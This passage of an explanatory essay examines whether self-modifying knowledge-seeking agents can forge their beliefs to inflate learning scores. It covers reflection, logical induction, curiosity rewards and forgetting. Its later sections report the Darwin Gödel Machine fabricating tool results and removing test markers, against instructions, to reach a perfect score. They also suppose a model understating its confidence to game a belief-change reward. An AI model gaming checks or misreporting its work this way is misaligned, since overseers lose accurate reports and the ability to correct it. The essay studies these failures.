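Too much trust causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its successor will either press it or have proved that someone will press it later, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. A knowledge-seeker that wanted to test the right lever eventually could likewise put off the experiment forever. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same paradox.

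Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. In the first, an agent begins with a strong theory and gives each successor a weaker one, which the stronger theory can justify relying on. An agent that begins seven levels up can rewrite itself seven times. The second uses an infinite sequence of theories. Each can justify relying on the next, but only for statements that a computer could check step by step, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". With discounted utility, this justifies an endless series of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares still regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

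They also found a difficulty with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only if it can prove that the change is strictly better than staying the same. The machine can't rule out that its own theory contains a contradiction. If it does, the unchanged machine could prove any statement and might happen to choose the best possible policy, so the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

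If all these problems were solved, proof would suit a change that makes the predictor faster without altering its output, because the agent could prove that the old and new code always give the same answers. Fallenstein and Soares think formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code but a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. A proof can't help an agent discover the faulty bulb, though. A knowledge-seeker calculates expected utility from ρ, and if ρ gives q6 no weight, there is no proof that adding q6 would increase expected utility. The proof shows that a change does no harm according to a formula, but it doesn't test the formula or the prior inside it.

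### Deferring to future beliefs

Philosophers have discussed whether people should trust the beliefs they expect to have later. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called reflection in his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*. In symbols,

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

If you learned that tomorrow you would think rain 70% likely, you should think it 70% likely now. This suggests a way for a knowledge-seeking agent to test any change to its beliefs. It can check whether, given that the change would leave it assigning probability r to A, it now assigns probability r to A.

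Honest learning passes the test because the agent would adopt its later belief now if it learned what that belief would be. The agent's probability for a charged battery is 0.9, and the meter reading will change it to either 0.973 or 0.692. If the agent learned that its later probability would be 0.973, it could infer that the meter would read "charged", and it would adopt 0.973 immediately. The plan to write 0.01 in the file fails because, even supposing it has carried out the plan, the agent still gives a charged battery a probability of 0.9.

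A weaker test would only compare the agent's present belief with the average of its possible later beliefs. An agent that is 90% sure its battery is charged could pass this test by rigging a random draw. With probability 0.9 it makes itself certain that the battery is charged, and otherwise certain that it is flat. Its later belief then averages 0.9, and its belief-change score averages 0.47 bits, as much as it could expect from opening the battery and looking. This scheme fails reflection because the draw has nothing to do with the battery. If the agent learned that it would later be certain the battery was charged, it would still think the battery only 90% likely to be charged.

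If a change satisfies reflection, the belief-change score and the truth-anchored score also agree. A tampered agent that estimates its truth-anchored score with its new beliefs gets the belief-change score, and reflection lets the agent use those new beliefs for the estimate before it makes the change. A designer who could reliably test for reflection could therefore score the agent without knowing the truth.

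Van Fraassen (1995) wrote that most of the principle's well-known counterexamples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Similarly, someone about to take a drug that will make them believe absurd things can predict those beliefs but has no reason to adopt them.

Another counterexample involves memory. A traveller is on her way to Shangri La, and its guards have tossed a fair coin to choose her route, the mountains for heads and the sea for tails. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memory of the voyage with a false memory of the mountains when she arrives. She is on the mountain road, so she knows that the coin landed heads, but she also knows that on arrival she will think heads only 50% likely, because she would remember the mountains either way. She shouldn't defer to that later belief, even though nobody replaces her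 memories and she never makes a mistake.

These cases count against reflection as a rule for everyone, since a reasonable person can expect to become unreasonable or forgetful. They are less damaging to reflection as a test for tampering, because such a test should reject these changes. For example, the test catches an agent that forgets what it saw in order to relearn it. Before deleting "left, light", the agent is sure that the lamp has lit and q1 is false, but it knows that it will give q1 a probability of 1/2 after the deletion. The deletion therefore fails the test, although pressing the lever again would pass if the agent tested it separately.

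But the test, like a fixed prior, keeps out anything to which the agent gives zero probability. If an engineer tells the agent that she will add q6 and give it a probability of 1/16, the agent will compare this with the zero probability it gives q6 now and reject the repair. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) describes van Fraassen's original principle as being about "learning or favorable epistemic changes in general". An agent would need some other way to recognise a favourable change.

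The agent's beliefs must also be intact when it applies the test. If it has already forged them, it would use the test to reject the original ones.

### Beliefs that improve with thinking

An agent can change its beliefs by observing or by thinking. It may be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 because it has not had time to work it out, even though the answer follows from what it already knows. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

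*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs reasonably fast on a computer and risks only a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits from its prices.

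Among many other results, they proved two that resemble reflection:

- For any sequence of statements that a computer can list efficiently, a logical inductor's probabilities come to match the ones it expects to have later.
- On the supposition that it will later think a statement more than 95% likely, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.95 now, even if it currently thinks the statement unlikely.

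Both hold only approximately and in the long run. The second also leaves room for paradoxes that an embedded agent could meet. Suppose that a circuit reads the agent's file tomorrow, lights a lamp if the file gives the lamp less than a 50% chance of lighting, and otherwise leaves it dark. Whichever outcome the agent then thinks more likely, the other will happen. Strict reflection would have the agent defer to its later belief even here. But if it learned that this belief would be exactly 0.5, it would know that the lamp would stay dark. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow their reasoner to disagree with its future self about such statements. Over a series of them, its probabilities approach 0.5 so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.5 they will fall on.

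This kind of reasoner can also learn to trust the formal theory it works from, even though it can't get that trust from a proof. For any length it can name, it comes to believe that no proof of that length will lead to a contradiction, but it never becomes certain that the theory is consistent in general. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls this a slightly weaker, "finitary" trust.

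The algorithm can also raise a statement's probability from zero later. On any given day, it gives a positive probability to only a finite list of statements, and every statement it hasn't yet considered has a probability of zero. In the limit, no statement that is consistent with its theory stays at zero. A fixed scoring prior can't raise q6's probability from zero.

The main weakness of the logical induction criterion, for someone designing a knowledge-seeking agent, is that it applies to the whole infinite sequence of beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a finite number of changes doesn't affect whether a sequence meets it. An agent could therefore forge its beliefs every day for a million days, return to honest ones, and still be a logical inductor. The criterion ensures that no trader can keep profiting from the errors forever, but it can't be used to judge any particular change.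 It also assumes that the process supplying the theorems is truthful and that the computer runs the algorithm as written.

Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm is impractical, has poor guarantees about how quickly it learns, and doesn't make decisions. It wouldn't tell an agent which predictor to install.

### Updates that do not follow Bayes' rule

*Radical Probabilism* takes its name from the philosophy of Richard Jeffrey, who denied that every rational change of belief must come from learning some fact with certainty. A person who sees a cloth in dim light may become 80% sure that it is red without being able to name any certain fact that justifies the number. Demski extends this to changes of belief that come from thinking longer. He accepts that the standard argument for Bayes' rule works when an agent knows in advance how it will update, but a finite agent often can't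 know this until it has finished thinking.

Jeffrey's more permissive view still rules out some forgeries. A rational agent's beliefs must not expose it to a certain loss, and two of the earlier schemes do:

- If the agent's probability for a charged battery is 0.9 and it has already decided to write 0.01 tonight, a bookmaker who knows this can sell it a ticket today for 90 cents that pays $1 if the battery is charged. Tomorrow he can buy the ticket back for 1 cent.
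- If the agent keeps swapping 0.9 and 0.1 to collect 5.07 bits a cycle, the bookmaker can buy a ticket whenever it costs 10 cents and sell it back at 90 cents. The essay argues that rational beliefs must eventually settle down, for the same reason.

However, an agent can't detect rigging by checking whether a change has the form of an update, because every change has that form. Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both used "virtual evidence", in which a person states only how strongly some evidence favours one hypothesis over another, without describing the evidence. If a metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin for an ancient object by 4 to 1 and an anthropologist's study favours an alien one by 2 to 1, together they favour an earthly origin by 2 to 1. Overwriting a 0.9 probability that a battery is charged with 0.01 is also a correct update, on virtual evidence of 891 to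 1 that the battery is flat. Five "flat" readings in a row would be slightly stronger evidence. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the numbers came from a meter, so the agent has to know where they came from.

Demski makes the same distinction with the example of a psychedelic pill that would alter a person's beliefs at random. A radical probabilist would refuse to trust the resulting beliefs, because they trust only the output of what he calls a "virtuous epistemic process", such as thinking hard about a question. But he admits that people have no clean specification of their own thinking, and don't know exactly what would continue it and what would disrupt it.

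He also knows of no satisfactory version of information theory for beliefs that change in this way. A designer could let a knowledge-seeker improve its beliefs by thinking, but wouldn't know how many bits to award it for doing so.

Two reasoners can each meet all of Jeffrey's standards and still not trust each other, however long one of them has been thinking. So a new predictor could meet them all and the old one could still have no reason to defer to it. The two would eventually agree on questions where good feedback is available. They could settle their differences about the lamp by pressing levers, but if the battery had no meter, they might disagree about it forever.

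## Has anything like this been seen in systems that were built?

No computer can add up the weights of every possible program, so engineers who want a curious agent use a neural network as its predictor and reward the agent based on the network's forecasts. They rarely want knowledge for its own sake. Many games and robot tasks give no reward until the agent has done a long series of things right, and a bonus for finding something new gives it a reason to keep exploring until then.

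Most of these agents can't edit their own files. But the predictor that scores them trains on whatever they choose to look at, so they change it just by deciding where to go.

### Four substitutes for information gain

- Prediction error pays the agent when the network forecasts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖². Here f is the network's forecast after observation x and action a, x′ is what the agent saw next, and φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers.
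- Novelty against a trained network needs two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns every image into a list of numbers, and the second trains to imitate it. The reward is the second network's error, which is large for images unlike those it has trained on.
- Disagreement needs several networks that train on the same observations. The reward is the spread of their forecasts.
- Learning progress is the fall in the predictor's error. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) describes the usual calculation, which compares the error on the same data before and after an update.

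The rewards differ for the lever that lights the lamp on a fair coin toss. A network that has learned all it can about this lever always forecasts 0.5, so the squared-error reward stays at 0.25 however the coin lands. The other three rewards fall to zero because there are only two pictures to imitate, all the networks agree on 0.5, and the error has stopped falling.

| Reward | Pay per press, once the network has learned the coin lever | What makes an old sight pay again |
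|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25, forever | The network trains on other things and its old forecasts get worse |
| Novelty against a trained network | 0 | The second network trains on other images and loses its imitation of this one |
| Disagreement | 0 | The networks forget the sight in different ways |
| Learning progress | 0 | The network forgets the sight, then learns it again |

The zeros depend on the assumption that the networks learn perfectly. None of the four rewards measures learning relative to a fixed scoring prior, because each new reward is measured from whatever the network knows at the time.

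### True but useless information

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first of these rewards to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used raw prediction error in 1991. It soon became clear that this reward draws agents to randomness. That same year, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents when their errors shrink over time, and Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer returned to this idea, known as learning progress, in 2007.

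Researchers returned to prediction error because it is easy to compute. Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Their better-performing version still scored more game points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. The noise problem didn't appear in the games, so the researchers built a nine-room maze to show it, with a goal in the room furthest from the start. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while one that also had a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Then they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The curious agents learned much more slowly, although some still learned to reach the goal after a long enough run.

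Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found a similar trap that they hadn't set up deliberately. Their agents explored randomly generated 3D mazes with a standard set of actions that included firing a weapon. The agent that sought prediction error learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways it couldn't predict.

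The table gives averages over 30 runs. The last row is for an agent rewarded directly for entering new parts of the maze, as measured by its true coordinates.

| Agent | Area covered with no task reward | The same, with firing disabled | Score for reaching goals | The same, with noise on part of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity bonus | 191 | 217 | 27.0 | 11.6 |
| Prediction error | 72 | 87 | 23.8 | 7.7 |
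| Episodic curiosity | 475 | 492 | 26.2 | 18.7 |
| Paid for new ground | 796 | 795 | 56.7 | 38.8 |

The first column is the clearest evidence against prediction error, since the curious agent covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no curiosity. Removing the agent's weapon barely helped. Savinov and colleagues suspected from their videos that the agent without a weapon stood close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the whole view.

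The screen noise results are weaker evidence. The prediction-error agent lost 68% of its score, but the agent with no bonus lost more than half, and the agent rewarded for reaching new ground lost about a third even though noise can't affect its bonus. So noise makes the task harder for every agent, and only part of the prediction-error agent's loss can come from being attracted to the noise.

Savinov and colleagues' own design, episodic curiosity, compares each observation with a memory of up to 200 earlier ones. A trained network estimates whether the agent could have reached the present observation from any of them in a few steps, and the agent earns a bonus only if it couldn't. A new television channel is one button press away from the old one, so switching channels earns nothing. The design solves the problem by not rewarding information, so a noticeboard one step away would also earn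 the agent nothing, however much it could learn by reading it.

Another remedy was to train one network to imitate a second, fixed one. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the world, a network too simple for its task, and training that fails to find the best forecasts. Only the first is a good reason to explore. The imitation task removes the second and third, because the fixed network always gives the same answer for the same image and the imitator is capable of matching it. With no game score as a reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are rare. When the game score was added to the imitation reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

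A noisy TV still attracts this kind of agent. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports that, in a maze with such a TV, imitation error kept rewarding TV watching more than a version with an added memory of past surprises did. The agent with the added memory took fewer watching actions and was the only curious agent to beat the plain baseline, by 0.9 to 0.85. Imitation error probably stays high because every screen of noise is a new image, and the fixed network gives a definite output for it that the second network hasn't learned yet. The agent can therefore keep collecting true but useless facts, like an agent that opens envelopes containing the results of its own coin tosses.

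These agents most resemble the 2011 knowledge-seeker, which also prefers random patterns to levers. They haven't altered their records, and everything they see is real. Rewarding learning progress would in principle avoid this attraction to randomness, but Burda and colleagues found that such measures take a lot of computation at scale. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) also notes that learning progress is difficult to compute and seems to need a separate evaluation step.

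### Rewards that rise when a network forgets

All of these bonuses are supposed to fall as a place becomes familiar. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, tested this in the Atari game Jamesbond, which always starts with the same screen. The imitation-error bonus for that screen rose during training, even though the agent had seen no other screen more often.

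The cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks tend to lose what they have learned as they train on something else. Hwang and colleagues reproduced it on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent saw each square as its own random list of 32 numbers. The agent wandered at random for a million steps and couldn't step back onto its starting square.

- If the experimenters never reset the agent, the bonus for the starting square rose.
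- If they returned the agent to the start every 200 steps, the bonus fell.
- If they returned it to the start after 10 steps, then 20, then 30 and so on, the bonus rose again.

The third case resembles a game in which the agent improves. As the agent survives longer, the network trains on more other scenes before it sees the first scene again.

To measure the harm, the researchers used a simpler bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has made an observation, and multiplied N by a factor slightly below 1 at each iteration. An observation made 100 times earns a bonus of 0.1, but with a factor of 0.999 the bonus returns to 1 after about 4,600 iterations without a visit. On a task with six rooms, the agent with a perfect count reached an average reward of 0.6 within ten million steps. A factor of 0.9995 lowered the reward, and 0.999 reduced it to almost nothing.

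Other researchers had seen the same fault earlier. *Never Forget* (2019) plotted the bonuses of a prediction-error agent on a map of its game and found that curiosity about old paths rose suddenly at about episodes 250 and 2,150. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) found that an imitating network learns mainly about the states the agent has visited recently. The paper's remedy was to store old examples and keep training on them, much as Schmidhuber advised agents to keep all their data.

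Hwang and colleagues' remedy was to keep several networks. When the bonus jumps to ten times its recent average, the agent stores its current network and starts a new one, retrieving the old one when it sees a similar scene again. Oudeyer and colleagues' earlier Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity also gave each region its own expert, but had to store every example. Across 16 Atari games, with three runs each, Hwang and colleagues' method scored higher than plain imitation error in about half. In Jamesbond it averaged 13,073, compared with 2,946 for plain imitation error. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, compared with 210, perhaps because the game's screens are so alike that the agent divided them badly.

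Even in Jamesbond, the fix only partly worked. The bonus for the first screen rose briefly and then stayed level, when it should have fallen. The game scores also measure how well the agent played, not how much time it had been spending in areas it had already visited.

Some designers cause the same effect on purpose. *Never Give Up* (2020) describes a bonus that starts afresh in every episode, so a state the agent has visited thousands of times can earn as large a bonus as a new one. A second, slower bonus gradually discourages such visits. The grid of visited places in *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) also resets with each game, because an agent that permanently stops being rewarded for visiting a place may never return when it needs to. Savinov and colleagues' episodic memory starts empty each time for similar reasons. Rewarding rediscovery can help an agent play well, but the reward would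 be misleading as a measure of knowledge.

Measures of learning progress have their own version of the fault, which *CURIOUS* (2018) turns into an advantage. Its agent practises several kinds of task and concentrates on those where its success rate is changing fastest, in either direction. When the agent's skill at one task declined, the measured progress for that task rose, and the agent went back to practise it. The researchers couldn't trigger forgetting at will, so they also simulated a sensor failure to test how the agent recovered.

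Like the belief-change score, this measure rises both when the agent loses a skill and when it regains it. The danger is limited because the measure is used only to choose which task to practise. The agent still earns its reward by completing tasks, so it has no reason to lose a skill deliberately.

These failures inflate the score without anyone intending it, and designers can't expect to remove them completely. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats forgetting as a basic property of any system that updates its beliefs, and notes that networks forget even when their task never changes. The score is also hard to correct afterwards. According to *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), the imitation-error bonus doesn't clearly correspond to a number of visits, and how fast it declines depends on how the network trains.

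### Agents that keep their own records

An agent can affect what it will later know about its past even without a file of memories. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple learners to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, sometimes with a visible path on the floor. A learner with 16 adjustable weights per action and a view of the shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The researchers didn't design the learners to use the path as memory, and the effect arose from what the learners saw. If an agent leaves the path itself, it can also disturb that part of its memory.

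Agents built from language models can keep written notes of what they have done. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) proposes that users should be able to read these memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. The ban on editing would stop an embedded knowledge-seeker from forging its own memories, but users could still forge them by adding or deleting entries, the case that Orseau and Ring studied.

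A designer can also ask a language model for its beliefs, and might reward it for how far its stated probabilities move as it gathers evidence. The model could then earn more by understating its initial confidence. Suppose that it gives the battery a 90% chance of being charged but reports 50%, then reads the meter and reports its honest posterior. By its own beliefs, its expected truth-anchored score is 0.64 bits, against 0.10 if it had reported 90% at the start.

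This can happen without the model planning it. If its opening answers vary by chance, training will strengthen the ones that led to higher rewards, and those will tend to be the least informed. As with the forged priors in the lever box, the fix is to use a starting point that the agent can't influence, such as the opening probability from an untrained copy of the model.

### A system that removed its own test markers

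The best-documented case of a built system falsifying its records is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself to become better at writing software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues based it on Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but dropped the requirement for proofs, which they considered impossible to meet in practice. The system tests each new version on programming tasks instead. It keeps an archive of versions from which it chooses the next parents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The language model stays fixed, and only the surrounding code changes. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on one benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another.

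The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the false records. When a conversation grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. It explained why the tests had finished so fast and concluded that its repair worked. This is a counterfeit history of the kind Orseau and Ring described, except that the agent wrote it and then relied on it as evidence.

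Zhang and colleagues asked their system to fix this fault. They ran it for 150 rounds and tested each version on three tasks, reasoning that a fault seen in one task would probably appear in the others. Every real tool call put special markers in the log, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool call. A version scored up to 1 for avoiding this, or up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the tasks.

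| Version | Score | What its changes did |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.67 | Improved the log and deleted invented tool results from the text, which reduced the fault |
| 114 | 2.0, the maximum | Stopped writing the markers, so the check no longer detected the fault |

Version 114 reached its perfect score after two modifications. The instructions prohibited the system from changing the markers. The invented tool results remained, and the researchers recognised the trick when they examined the modification.

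The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agent while it rewrote itself. They found that it cheated this way more often when the code was visible, but they didn't report the two rates. Hiding the code didn't prevent the cheating, because the agent could still rewrite the log that the check used.

The altered log misled the researchers, but it also serves as the system's memory of its faults, because each version reads the logs of its own tests to decide what to improve next. A descendant of version 114 would find no sign of the problem in the log and would have no reason to work on it. The alteration made both the score and the memory wrong, as happens when a knowledge-seeker edits its history.

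This case doesn't show that a curious agent would do the same, because the measure wasn't information gain. It does show a weakness in Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that a higher benchmark score means a better ability to self-improve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of such systems, credits the later Huxley-Gödel Machine with finding and resolving a mismatch between benchmark scores and the ability to self-improve.

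The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change how it kept its archive or chose parents. Its successor in *Hyperagents* (2026) can change the procedure that proposes and applies its modifications. That may make it better at improving itself, but the designers can no longer rely on that procedure staying as they wrote it.

### Did any agent plan to deceive itself?

No one appears to have documented a built agent that planned to change its predictor, prior or memory in order to raise a measure of its own learning. Curious agents in games are poor candidates because they can affect their networks only through what they look at, and forgetting is too slow for them to plan around. In Hwang and colleagues' runs of Jamesbond, some bonuses that had fallen rose again between 60 and 100 million frames of training. Their agents discounted future reward by 1% per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted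 for about 1/23,000 of its value. Such an agent would gain almost no discounted reward by staying away from something until it forgot it.

Version 114 is harder to judge. Its edit broke an explicit instruction and gave it a perfect score, and cheating was more common when the agent could read the check, which suggests that the language model sometimes used information about the scoring. But the check was hidden in this run, and the code comment beside the edit describes it only as a change to a structured format. The model could have removed the markers by accident while tidying the log, and the archive would then have favoured that version for its high score.

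The lack of a planned case is weak evidence of what a capable knowledge-seeker would do, because these systems had little opportunity to fake their learning deliberately. The agents with a curiosity reward couldn't edit their own code, and the one agent that could had no reward for learning. An experiment would need agents with both. It could give copies of an agent a way to overwrite their stored beliefs, and tell only some of them that their score depends on those beliefs. If the informed copies overwrote their beliefs more often, that would be evidence of planning.
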